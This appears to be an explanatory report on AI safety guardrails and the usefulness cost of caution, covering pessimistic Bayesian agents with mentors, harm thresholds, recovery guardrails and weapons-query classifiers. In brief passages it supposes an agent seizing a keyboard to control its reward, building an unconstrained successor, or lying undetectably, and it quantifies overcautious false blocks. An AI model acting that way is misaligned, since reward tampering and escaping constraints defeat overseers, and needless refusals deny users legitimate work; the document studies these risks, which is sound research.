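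The average rule does better in principle, but not at the error levels in the table. A distance of 7 percent rules out any threshold C of 7 percent or less, but a designer who divides a lifetime's risk among a million actions may need a C of one in 100 million.

Both conclusions assume that some theory predicts near-certain harm from the action. The average can be wrong by at most ε times the gap between the theories' highest and lowest harm probabilities. If every theory puts the risk of reading a file between 0 and 0.5 percent, a distance of 41 percent can shift the average by only about 0.2 percentage points. Both rules would then permit the action at a threshold of 1 percent. More actions meet this condition when the hypothesis space is narrow, but a narrow space is also more likely to leave out the true theory.

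The argument fails if the designer can limit the error in each theory's log weight. The designer can then lower the cutoff by a known factor, and more evidence can remove the additional theories this admits, except those no available evidence can test. Such a limit is most realistic when the system scores each theory on an explicit list. Even then, small errors can accumulate. If the system misjudges the evidence from each observation by 0.001 nats, always in the same direction, the error reaches 5 nats after 5,000 observations and keeps growing. A rival theory that loses only 0.0002 nats per observation, such as the theory that a fair coin lands heads 51 percent of the time, might then stay in the set indefinitely.

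It also fails if the designer can limit the relative error of the harm estimate. If the average rule's estimate is never too low by more than a factor of two, the designer only has to halve the threshold, and an update with an estimated risk of 0.1 percent still passes the new threshold of 0.5 percent. The limit would have to hold for every action an agent might find, and none of the measurements above establishes such a limit.

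A designer could instead set the margin from errors measured in tests. In *Superintelligent Agents*, Bengio and colleagues propose putting a confidence interval around each harm estimate and using a more conservative threshold where the estimate is uncertain. Such a guardrail could stay useful because it would add little caution where the estimates are reliable. But its safety would then depend on how well the tests represent the actions the agent later proposes, rather than on a proof.

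## Can a trusted mentor remove the cost?

In the bandit game, an episode ended as soon as the guardrail rejected every arm. A real system could instead hand the decision to a trusted mentor. The work then continues, and the mentor's choices provide evidence that the blocked system could not gather. Researchers have proved for several designs that a cautious agent with a mentor eventually does about as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. How much usefulness this restores depends on how good the mentor is and how long the agent takes to reach that level.

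### A pessimistic agent that can ask for help

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* ranks its theories by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until they hold more than a share β of the total. With β at 95 percent, the theories it ignores together hold less than 5 percent of the weight. The agent then follows the policy, or complete plan of action, with the best worst case across the theories it kept.

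To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one theory of the world and one model of the mentor's behaviour, in proportion to their posterior weights. It calculates the reward this mentor would earn in this world, and defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive amount. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent's worst-case reward is 0.5 and the sampled mentor would earn 0.8. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent defers with 15 percent probability. It also defers if its worst-case reward is zero no matter what it does.

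Cohen and Hutter prove three results, assuming that the true theory and the mentor's real policy are both among those the agent considers. First, the expected reward of the agent's policy eventually reaches at least the mentor's. Second, the probability of deferring falls to zero. Third, if β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, provided that a program can recognise the event within a set limit on computing time.

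Together, the first two results imply that the agent's worst-case estimate for behaving like the mentor rises towards the true value. As long as the mentor might do much better, the agent keeps deferring and sees where the mentor's actions lead, so the retained theories come to agree about those actions.

The theorem doesn't limit how long the process takes. A deferral probability that shrank as 1 divided by the tenth root of the number of steps would satisfy it, yet would still be 10 percent after 10 billion steps. Cohen and Hutter say they would have preferred finite bounds, but the only ones they knew of for agents in such general environments were on errors in predicting the results of the agent's own policy.

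### How pessimistic does the agent have to be?

Under the safety theorem, the probability that the agent causes the event first is at most (1 − β)/(c × w). Here w is the true theory's prior weight, and c is the relative weight of the copy described earlier, in which all rewards stop once the event happens.

For a true theory of 30 bits, an exception of 10 bits and a failure probability of 1 percent, 1 − β must be about 1 in 110 trillion, so the agent can ignore almost nothing.

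Reaching step 5,000 is also an event that has never happened before. A theory identical to the true one, except that rewards stop at step 5,000, fits everything the agent has seen until then. If the retained set includes this theory, the worst-case reward at step 5,000 is zero for every action, so the agent defers to the mentor.

Writing a step number n takes about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits. If 1 − β is 1 in 110 trillion and the true theory has nearly all the weight, the retained set includes such a copy for every step up to about 80 billion. At one decision a second, the mentor would choose every action for over 2,500 years. This estimate leaves out the bits needed to express "rewards stop at this step", and each of those bits would roughly halve it.

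Starting with a period under the mentor's control greatly reduces the number of compulsory deferrals. If that period raised the true theory's weight to 50 percent, 1 − β could be 1 in 200,000. The deferrals would then end before step 2,000, except at a few later steps with unusually short descriptions, such as step one million.

Cohen raised a similar doubt in a February 2020 post introducing the paper, writing that it is "not clear to me how useful the agent would be" at a level of pessimism known to be safe. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting, and Cohen thinks it is less likely to do better than a human. The post also suggests that much less pessimism may be enough to prevent some important failures. For example, an agent may be unsure whether its reward depends on satisfying its operators or on which keys someone presses on a particular keyboard. If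 it retains both theories, its worst-case reward from seizing the keyboard is low, because the operators would be unhappy. A designer who relied on this argument would have a more useful agent but would lose the theorem's guarantee against every unprecedented event.

### Golden Handcuffs: an imagined loss

Ebtekar and Cohen published a simpler design, together with a rate, in April 2026. Their agent averages over its theories by weight instead of following the most pessimistic one. It is cautious because some of its theories allow a reward as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After long experience of ordinary rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose. Ebtekar and Cohen call this state "Golden Handcuffs".

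Two triggers put a mentor in charge:

- The safety trigger fires when the agent's expected reward, under the best policy it can find, is −1 or lower. A mentor then chooses the next action.
- The random trigger fires with a probability that falls over time, whether or not anything looks dangerous. A mentor then acts for a longer stretch, so that the agent can learn what the mentor's way of working achieves.

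The safety trigger resembles a harm threshold. If the agent assigns probability p to receiving a reward of −L from now on, its expected reward is at most 1 − p(L + 1). This bound falls to −1 when p is 2/(L + 1). A 1 percent chance of permanent disaster is therefore enough to make the agent call the mentor when L is 199, and a 0.2 percent chance is enough when L is 999.

Suppose the shortest program that recognises an event is k bits long. If L is at least 2^(k + c), the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. The constant c is the same for all events, but Ebtekar and Cohen do not calculate it. Unlike the condition on β, this condition does not depend on the true theory's prior weight. A designer can therefore widen the hypothesis space without making the agent more cautious, which is not possible under the worst-case rule.

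### The regret bound, term by term

Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than some reference, here the best mentor. At each step, Ebtekar and Cohen take the future reward the best mentor could expect from the agent's current situation, subtract what the agent can expect, and square the difference if the mentor's figure is higher. They prove that the sum of these squares over T steps is, on average, at most the sum of five terms.

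In the table, w is the true theory's prior weight and m is the probability of choosing a given mentor when the random trigger fires. The discount factor γ sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

| Term | Loss that it covers | If L doubles | If the true theory's length doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
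| T^(2/3) ln T / (4(1 − γ)) | steps on which a randomly called mentor is in charge | no change | no change |
| 12(L + 1)² T^(1/3) / (1 − γ)² | random calls that interrupt the agent's own plans | × 4 | no change |
| 8L(L + 1)² ln(1/w) / (1 − γ)³ | safety calls that interrupt the agent's own plans | × 8 | × 2 |
| 4(L + 2)² T^(2/3) ln(1/w) / m² | errors in predicting what the agent and the mentors would achieve | × 4 | × 2 |
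| 6(L + 1)² T^(2/3) | mentor turns too short to show long-term results | × 4 | no change |

No term grows as fast as T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The true theory's prior weight appears only inside a logarithm. If that theory takes 60 bits to describe instead of 30, its prior weight is a billion times smaller, but this only doubles two of the terms. L appears squared or cubed, and it doubles with each extra bit in the description of the event to be avoided. Under this design, guarding against complicated events therefore adds much more to the loss than considering many theories does.

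The bound takes a very long time to become informative. Each squared difference is at most 1, so the total can never exceed T, and the bound is informative only when it is below T. With L at 999, γ at 0.99, a single mentor and a true theory of 30 bits, the bound's five terms add up to less than T only after about 7 × 10²³ steps. Doubling L multiplies that number by about 64. This upper limit covers every environment the agent can represent, and a real agent might learn far sooner, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

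### How much of the mentor's time does it take?

In the proof, the random trigger fires at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and the mentor then acts for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ at 0.99, the mentor's turns around step one million last 230 steps, and the gaps between them average about 100 steps. Around step one billion, the turns last 345 steps and the gaps average about 1,000. The table shows the resulting share of steps that mentors take.

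| Point in the agent's life | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around step one million | 19% | 70% | 96% |
| Around step one billion | 3% | 26% | 78% |
| Around step one trillion | 0.5% | 4% | 32% |

When γ is 0.99, mentors take about 320 million of the first billion steps. At one step a second, that is 44 years of full-time work for one person. An agent that looks ten times further ahead needs much more help, because a mentor must act for ten times as long to show a strategy's results.

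Mentors spend very little of this time on safety. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the safety trigger holds on at most L × ln(1/w)/(1 − γ) steps on average over the agent's whole life. If L is 999 and the true theory is 30 bits long, that is about 2 million steps, less than 1 percent of the time mentors spend on the first billion steps. They spend nearly all the rest on exploration that the agent is too cautious to do itself.

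A designer could call the mentor less often, but the agent would then learn more slowly. In the proof, making random calls a tenth as frequent multiplies the fourth term of the bound by 100. Mentors can also be trusted AI policies, which would save human time, but someone would then have to establish that those policies are safe. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest formal verification for this.

The agent can block many good actions while making few safety calls, because it makes one only when even the best available policy looks bad. If one familiar option still looks good, the agent takes it and avoids the unfamiliar one without asking. For example, a hospital system with one familiar, safe way to install an update would never request help with a faster way. It could learn about the faster way only if a mentor happened to use it during a random turn. The mentor therefore ends lock-in only for actions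 that the mentor would choose anyway.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

The Golden Handcuffs agent is uncomputable, and Cohen describes the earlier agent as intractable, so neither can run on a real computer. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces Bayesian inference with a simpler rule. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones.

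A situation counts as familiar if it is similar enough to one in which the mentor chose the action the agent now proposes. For example, if a mentor has approved an update on one server, the agent may install it on a very similar server without asking. The agent also occasionally asks at random, to learn how the mentor behaves.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that asking a mentor for help does not always prevent catastrophe. They divide the range of possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so an agent that asks in one section learns nothing about the others. In the worst case, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

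The positive result needs further assumptions. An action that the mentor chose in one situation must be almost as safe in a similar one, with any extra risk limited by the distance between the two situations. The mentor's policy must also come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Under these assumptions, the agent's rate of asking the mentor approaches zero as the planned number of steps grows, and so does its extra chance of ever causing a catastrophe, compared with the mentor's.

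The first assumption depends on how the system measures similarity. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good measure would have to treat the two spots as very different. The paper's algorithm needs to calculate similarity perfectly, which the paper compares to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has such a detector.

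The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It also uses a stricter comparison than the two Bayesian designs. Cohen and Hutter, like Ebtekar and Cohen, compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current situation. If the agent had already destroyed a hospital's records, the mentor could do no better from then on, and the agent would count as matching the mentor. The Bayesian designs therefore rely on their separate safety theorems to rule out such disasters. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same point and acts independently throughout, so losing the records would count against the agent for the rest of the run.

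Under this stricter standard, the number of questions and the total lost reward both grow roughly as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table shows the resulting share of steps on which the agent asks, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Dimensions (n) | Share of steps with a question, for a run of one billion steps | Length of run needed to reach 1% |
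|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 10⁸ steps |
| 2 | 3% | 10¹² steps |
| 10 | 39% | 10⁴⁴ steps |
| 100 | 90% | 10⁴⁰⁴ steps |

A description of a hospital's computer system would probably need far more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The agent starts with no data and learns only by asking, so its questions have to cover the whole space of situations. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial dataset could considerably reduce the number of questions. Golden Handcuffs avoids this dependence on the number of dimensions, since its main terms grow as T^(2/3) in any environment, but it assumes Bayesian inference that no computer can perform.

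### How safe does the mentor have to be?

Every guarantee here is relative to the mentor. If the mentor causes a disaster, none of the theorems has failed.

With γ at 0.99, mentors in the Golden Handcuffs design take about 320 million of the first billion steps. If each of those steps had a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 96 percent. Keeping that near 3 percent would require a chance of 1 in 10 billion per step. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the application.

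The mentor's job is easier in one respect than that of a supervisor who vetoes bad actions, because the mentor only has to know one safe thing to do next. The supervisor must recognise every dangerous proposal, including long sequences of steps that each look harmless. Cohen and Hutter argue that people might fail to recognise a complicated route to disaster and still be trusted not to take it themselves.

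Ebtekar and Cohen point out that each mentor inherits the results of what other policies have done, and that it is unclear whether mentors can feasibly avoid every bad event from there. The safety trigger also tends to bring in the mentor in novel situations, where a human's experience is least relevant. And if the agent has created a successor without the same safety constraints, a mentor who takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

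Using several mentors helps the agent learn but weakens the protection. The guarantee covers only what none of the mentors would do, so the most reckless one sets the limit. The agent may also adopt a mentor's bad habit. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for a particular event, the theorem guarantees that the agent won't cause any of the first 36 occurrences. After a mentor has caused that many, the agent may do the same thing without asking.

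### Matching the mentor, not surpassing it

In the earlier example, a guardrail with perfect knowledge earned 80 units of reward and a worst-case rule earned 30, so not knowing the true theory lost 50 units. If a mentor with the same safety standard earns 60 units, an agent that learns to match the mentor recovers 30 of those 50, but the theorems don't guarantee that it will recover any of the other 20.

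An agent that simply imitated the mentor might recover the same 30. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) develops an idealised imitator of this kind. If the demonstrator's probability of causing an event is bounded, so is the imitator's. Cohen and Hutter accept that the main reason to prefer their reward-seeking agent is that it may do much better than some mentors.

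They prove this only for a toy case. A mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0.5, averaging 0.75. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. They do not show how much more often, and neither action is dangerous or new.

For more complicated tasks, Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent with β at 99 percent should be able to use any pattern in its observations that is at least 99 percent likely to be real. They suggest, with some hesitation, that people miss such patterns "very often". This is plausible, but the argument weakens as β rises. At the 1 in 110 trillion calculated above, the agent could count on using only patterns that were almost certain to be real, and people probably miss far fewer of those.

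It is easier to prove that an agent can surpass its mentor when the environment is much simpler. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proves a regret bound for an agent that can pass decisions to an adviser, when there are finitely many possible environments, each with finitely many states. As Plaut and colleagues describe the result, the agent's reward approaches the best possible, even with a mediocre adviser, as long as the adviser takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The agent can then treat any action the adviser might take as safe and work out which of those actions earns the most reward. But the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states, and a system in a hospital will hardly ever encounter exactly the same state twice.

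## Can caution be aimed where it matters?

A mentor reduces the loss of usefulness by trying actions that the cautious system will not take. Designers can also change the rule so that it blocks fewer harmless actions. Each change proposed so far gives up part of the worst-case guarantee, though not always the same part.

### Pessimism about chosen questions

In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen describes a version of the worst-case method for training an agent. An adversary learns a model of the world that predicts the lowest possible rewards while still explaining the agent's past observations and rewards almost as well as the best available model. The agent then trains inside this model. The more loosely the model is allowed to fit the data, the more pessimistic the agent becomes.

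Suppose the training data contain many lies, and people caught and punished all of them. The data fit both a model in which people punish only the lies they can recognise and one in which every lie is punished. The adversary picks the second because it predicts lower rewards. The agent therefore learns not to lie, even in ways that no human could detect.

The same adversary could pick a model in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays, and the agent would avoid a harmless trip. Cohen suggests being pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as "Am I telling a lie right now?", and neutral about the rest. A guardrail built this way would use the highest probability that any retained theory assigns to a statement being a lie, but would average the theories' probabilities on questions about ferries.

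This could prevent many false blocks. In the earlier example of 1,000 retained theories with independent errors, the worst-case rule blocked 63 percent of harmless actions. If only 20 of those theories ever raise false alarms about lying, and the others can no longer block an action by themselves, the figure falls to 2 percent.

However, this protection covers only the questions on the list, while Cohen and Hutter's theorem needs no such list. An agent that is pessimistic only about lying might truthfully announce that it is about to sink the ferry, and then sink it. Designers would also have to judge in advance which theories are too silly to consider, and they could dismiss a true one. Before anyone noticed that grapefruit juice makes some common medicines dangerous, the idea would have sounded almost as arbitrary as a curse on Tuesday ferries.

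The system would also still be too cautious in some cases within the chosen question. For example, a system that avoids anything a plausible theory counts as a lie might refuse to round a number or simplify an explanation.

### Making the wrong theories more complex

Cohen's other proposal is to give unwanted theories longer descriptions, so that less pessimism is needed. The example comes from a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021, in which designers use videos labelled by people to train an AI system to report whether a diamond is still in its vault. The training might produce a reporter that reveals the system's own information about the diamond, or one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief fooled the camera, the second reporter would wrongly say that the diamond was still there.

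A pessimistic system keeps both reporters and raises the alarm if either indicates that the diamond is gone. How pessimistic it must be depends on the reporters' relative weights. Suppose the shortest program for the reporter that imitates people is 10 bits shorter than the honest reporter's. The honest reporter then has about a thousandth of the other's weight, so the plausibility cutoff α must be slightly below 0.1 percent to keep it. That cutoff also keeps a copy of the leading theory with an 8-bit exception about Tuesday ferries, because the copy has about 0.4 percent of the original's weight.

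If a better training method makes the imitating reporter 7 bits longer, the honest reporter has an eighth of the imitating reporter's weight. A cutoff of 5 percent then keeps the honest reporter and drops the ferry theory.

A cutoff that high would rarely satisfy the worst-case theorem's condition on α. The system is safe from this thief only if the designer has correctly estimated the difference in complexity, and the system may drop true theories about other dangers if those theories take longer to describe. According to Cohen, many attempted solutions to the diamond problem fail to eliminate the bad reporter but seem to force it to be more complex.

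Cohen adds that if pessimism hampers an agent too much, the failure is at least graceful rather than catastrophic, but this is true only where doing nothing is safe.

### Counting only the harm that an action adds

The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty*, the 2026 paper from Bengio's research organisation LawZero, estimates the probability of harm if it releases an answer, p₁, and if it withholds it, p₀. It then converts both to log-odds and calculates the increase:

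Δ = max(0, ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)])

The guardrail withholds the answer if Δ is at least α, which is Bengio and colleagues' symbol for a harm threshold like C in the earlier rules. This α is unrelated to the plausibility cutoff. A smaller α blocks more answers because it permits less added harm.

Suppose an assistant advises hospital staff about a server that may lose patient records. The threshold is 0.69, which corresponds to doubling the odds of harm.

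| Risk if the assistant withholds its advice | Risk if it gives the advice | Increase in log-odds | Log-odds rule | Fixed limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0 | releases | blocks |
| 10% | 11% | 0.11 | releases | blocks |
| 10% | 18% | 0.68 | releases | blocks |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 2.30 | withholds | permits |

The fixed limit blocks even the advice that would halve the risk, because the remaining risk is still above 1 percent. The log-odds rule avoids that mistake but is very strict where the background risk is tiny. It withholds advice that adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point of risk (last row) but releases advice that adds eight percentage points (third row).

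Bengio and colleagues clip probabilities very close to 0 or 1 to keep the log-odds finite, which also reduces this strictness. If the lower clipping point were 0.01 percent, both risks in the last row would count as 0.01 percent, and the guardrail would release the advice. The designer's choice of clipping point therefore also determines which risks are too small to count.

The rule sets no fixed limit on the total probability of harm. Ten answers that each almost double the odds could together raise them about a thousandfold, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 percent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable releases could add up in this way, and suggest dividing a total risk budget among them. If the increases compound, and 1,000 answers together may at most double the odds, each answer may raise them by only 0.07 percent. Such a strict threshold would bring back many of the blocks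 that the comparison was meant to avoid.

The paper's safety theorem also measures harm by the Bayesian posterior, not by the true theory. If the data contain no evidence of a danger, an accurate posterior may miss it, and the theorem does not cover that case.

Bengio and colleagues warn that the rule assumes withholding an action is the conservative choice. Suppose a car is heading for a wall, and the chance of a crash is 90 percent if the AI system does nothing and 97 percent if it swerves left. The rule correctly forbids the swerve, but the car will probably still crash. They say that such settings need a separate analysis of the threshold, and that an agent needs a cautious default action to use when its proposed action looks too risky.

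### Replacing a blocked action with a safer one

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built ReGuard, a guardrail that supplies the replacement action. Its monitor estimates how close the agent will come to failure if it takes the proposed action and then does everything possible to stay safe. If the monitor predicts failure, a fallback policy chooses a different action. Otherwise the agent's proposed action goes ahead.

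This test is more permissive than asking whether an action looks dangerous. For example, a car may drive towards an obstacle as long as it can still turn away in time.

Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard, a small language model, by trial and error in simulators. The training signal came from outcomes, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, rather than from the wording of the agent's proposals. In the main test, language models steered a simulated car past obstacles using only text descriptions of the scene. The table compares ReGuard with an ideal guardrail that had access to the simulation's exact state, and with several alternatives.

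| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed | Recoverable actions wrongly flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, with the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% | 0% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% | 1% |
| Fallback trained on a language model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% | not measured |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% | 100% |

The last column shows the rate of false blocks, which is only 1 percent for ReGuard. The general-purpose language models, which had no training for this task, show that a guardrail can be both overcautious and unsafe. GPT-4o flagged every action from which the car could have recovered, yet the car still crashed or left the road in more than two thirds of the runs when GPT-4o chose the safety actions.

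ReGuard's weakness is that its monitor flagged only 56 percent of the actions from which its own fallback policy could not recover. Pandya and colleagues explain that the monitor overestimates what the fallback can do. Permitting every action that seems recoverable keeps false blocks rare, but it makes the car's safety depend on the accuracy of that estimate.

They also compared ReGuard with a guardrail that could only stop the car. The stop-only version had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash. A real car approaching an obstacle at speed can't avoid a crash that way. The stop-only version also reached the goal no more often than the unguarded agents.

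Adding a fallback policy to the stop-only monitor did not help much, even though one of the fallback policies performed almost as well as the ideal guardrail when it drove the whole way. The monitor had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often raised the alarm too late to recover. Adding a safe alternative to an existing guardrail therefore works only if the monitor acts early enough for the alternative to prevent the crash.

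Recovery also helped when the AI system could only give advice. In tests with a simulated human driver, ReGuard intervened on 62 percent of the steps. Its advice raised the success rate from 44.9 to 64.2 percent and cut failures from 54.7 to 25.4 percent. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, failures fell much less, from 67.8 to 57.1 percent.

None of these figures is a proven bound. The method learns from simulated failures, so it needs a simulator whose safety outcomes are reliable. Pandya and colleagues note that many uses of AI agents lack one. A worst-case rule doesn't need simulated failures, but it gives no guidance once every option looks dangerous.

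### Adjusting caution after each loss

A designer could also start with a guess about how cautious to be and correct it from experience. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give a simple rule for doing so. A single number, λ, sets how boldly the system acts. After each decision, the system observes the loss ℓ, between 0 and 1, and updates the setting:

λ(next) = λ + η(ε − ℓ)

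Here ε is the average loss the designer will accept, and η controls the size of each adjustment. If ε is 5 percent and η is 0.1, each harmless action raises λ by 0.005 and each harmful one lowers it by 0.095, so one harmful action cancels the effect of 19 harmless ones.

Lekeufack and colleagues prove that after t decisions, the average loss is at most

ε + [(λ₁ − λₛ)/η + K]/t

where λ₁ is the starting value and λₛ is a cautious setting that keeps the average loss within ε over any K steps. The proof requires no prior weights and no true theory in a hypothesis space. It holds even if an opponent chooses the events, as long as a safe enough setting exists.

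The result limits the rate of harm, not the risk of any particular action. With η at 0.1, a starting value of 0.5, a safe setting of 0 and K equal to 1, the extra term is 6/t. After 1,000 actions, the bound allows 56 harms, and it would still allow six if ε were one in a million.

Starting from a more cautious setting lowers that number, but λ keeps rising after every harmless action. Unless even the boldest setting is harmless, the system will eventually cause harm, and it will become more careful only after that. That may be acceptable for a robot that drops parts in a factory, but not for an AI system whose first serious mistake could be irreversible.

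The method avoids a lot of unnecessary caution when the system can survive its losses. Lekeufack and colleagues tested it on a recorded scene of pedestrians, which a simulated robot had to cross without hitting anyone.

| Planner | Time to reach the goal | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 8.6 seconds | yes |
| Conformal, slowest adjustment | 20.0 seconds | yes |
| Conformal, three faster adjustments | 16.2 to 17.4 seconds | no |
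| Adaptive prediction regions | 24.7 to 27.2 seconds | yes |
| Conservative | never | no |

The adaptive method drew a region around each pedestrian's predicted position and enlarged the regions after a wrong prediction. An error about someone far away could therefore make the robot freeze, and pedestrians sometimes walked into it while it stood still. The conformal planner adjusted only to how close people actually came, so errors about distant pedestrians did not make it more cautious. These results come from a single scene. The collision at the slowest adjustment rate also shows that the long-run guarantee does not protect every person the robot meets.

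In a stock-trading simulation with a poor forecasting model, the conformal method's losses settled at the permitted 25 percent a year, while a more conservative method's losses stayed well below that. When the forecasts were good, however, the conservative method gave up much of the possible gain.

The system must also find out promptly what happened. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) later applied the method to robots that share a space, where each robot learns after one step whether its predictions were right. A hospital, by contrast, might not discover for months that an update had corrupted its records, and the system would keep becoming less cautious in the meantime.

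Designers can sometimes move the losses into a simulator or a set of past cases. Lekeufack and colleagues give a version that chooses λ using n such cases and keeps the expected loss on the next one at or below ε. Their formula requires n to be at least about 1/ε, even if the chosen setting causes no losses in any of the cases. If ε is one in a million, the designer needs about a million harmless cases, so a very small harm threshold still reduces usefulness in this version.

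### Averaging the theories

The simplest way to block fewer actions is to use the average harm estimate instead of the highest. At the first decision of the bandit game, this more than halved the false blocks but let through some arms that were too risky. *Safety from Honesty* also relies on an averaged estimate, since its predictor approximates the probability of harm given all the data.

Averaging still provides some protection against the worst theories. If the average harm probability is 1 percent, the theories that put the risk above 10 percent must together hold less than 10 percent of the posterior weight, because otherwise they alone would push the average above 1 percent. A designer can limit the theories that put the risk above 1 percent to at most 5 percent of the weight by setting the threshold for the average at 0.05 percent.

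This claim is only as reliable as the weights. Whichever theory is true, averaging guarantees only that the true risk is at most the average divided by that theory's weight. In the committee of ten, the average was 0.89 percent and each member had a tenth of the weight, so the risk could be at most 8.9 percent. The worried member's estimate was 8 percent, close to that limit.

A designer with ten theories could use this limit by lowering the threshold tenfold. But when there are billions of theories, the true one may have so little weight that the limit is far above 100 percent and provides no information.

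### When pessimism improves the result

Caution doesn't always reduce usefulness. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, studied a common way to get better answers from a language model. The model writes many answers to the same question, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Generating more answers improves accuracy at first, but beyond some point accuracy falls, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model overrates. An agent that searches through possible actions finds the mistakes in a guardrail's harm estimates in the same way.

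In work presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from the reward model's score for each answer. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so a larger error indicates a less reliable score. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems as they shifted weight from the score to the penalty.

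| Weight on the penalty | Best accuracy at any number of candidates | Accuracy with 512 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward model only) | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 (penalty only) | 81.3% | 79.8% |

Moderate to strong pessimism gave the best results, and using the penalty alone gave slightly worse ones. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, it raised a correct answer from 976th to first.

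The penalty's effect depends on what it measures as well as its size. When Yu and colleagues trained the network to predict a random network's features instead of the reward model's, no penalty weight improved the best accuracy. They also argue that an earlier method was too conservative because it penalised all unusual answers equally, including better ones.

The best amount of pessimism depended on how reliable the scores were. The researchers trained the penalty only on school mathematics, then tested it on a varied set of harder reasoning tasks. With 512 candidates, the reward model alone picked a correct answer 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for the score and penalty combined and 22.1 percent for the penalty alone.

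Yu and colleagues prove an advantage only in a simplified linear setting with strong assumptions, and their method does not limit the probability of a harmful answer. They expect similar benefits for safety tasks but did not test any. Their system's task is also easier than a guardrail's, because pessimism only changes which candidate answer the user gets and never leaves them without one.

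## What do guardrails already in use show?

Most guardrails that companies run today use a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples that gives each request or answer a single score, and block anything that scores above a threshold. Current guardrails do not compare theories of the world and act on the worst one, so their false blocks show how much usefulness ordinary caution loses, not how much the worst-case rule would lose. But the data on false blocks come from real users and realistic tasks, which the bandit game lacks.

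### A classifier for weapons questions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company generates training examples for the classifiers from a written set of rules, called a constitution. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the 2025 system refused 0.38 percent of production traffic and increased computation by 23 percent, which limited its practical use.

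The successor works in two stages. A probe, which is a calculation on the model's internal activations that takes very little compute, scores every exchange. If that score is high enough, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines whether the system blocks it. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05 percent of queries. Some of those flags may have been correct, so at most 0.05 percent of queries were wrongly flagged. Anthropic puts the added compute at about 1 percent.

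The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, or 110 exchanges for each one that the whole system flagged. It can be that cautious because a false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't block an answer. A designer could similarly use a worst-case rule to trigger slower and more exact inference. This would help with theories that further computation can rule out, but not with those that no available evidence can test.

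The table compares four versions that Cunningham and colleagues built. The costs are relative to the first version, not to the cost of running the language model.

| Version | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on requests and answers | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 0.036% | 28% |
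| Two stages, with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5% |

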